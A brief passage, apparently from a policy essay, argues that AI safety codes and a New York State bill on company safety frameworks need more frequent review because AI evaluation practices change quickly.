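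Frequent revision would help with both problems. The Code's lead drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would have the state set minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. Even yearly review is slow for AI evaluation, where OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after four and a half months.
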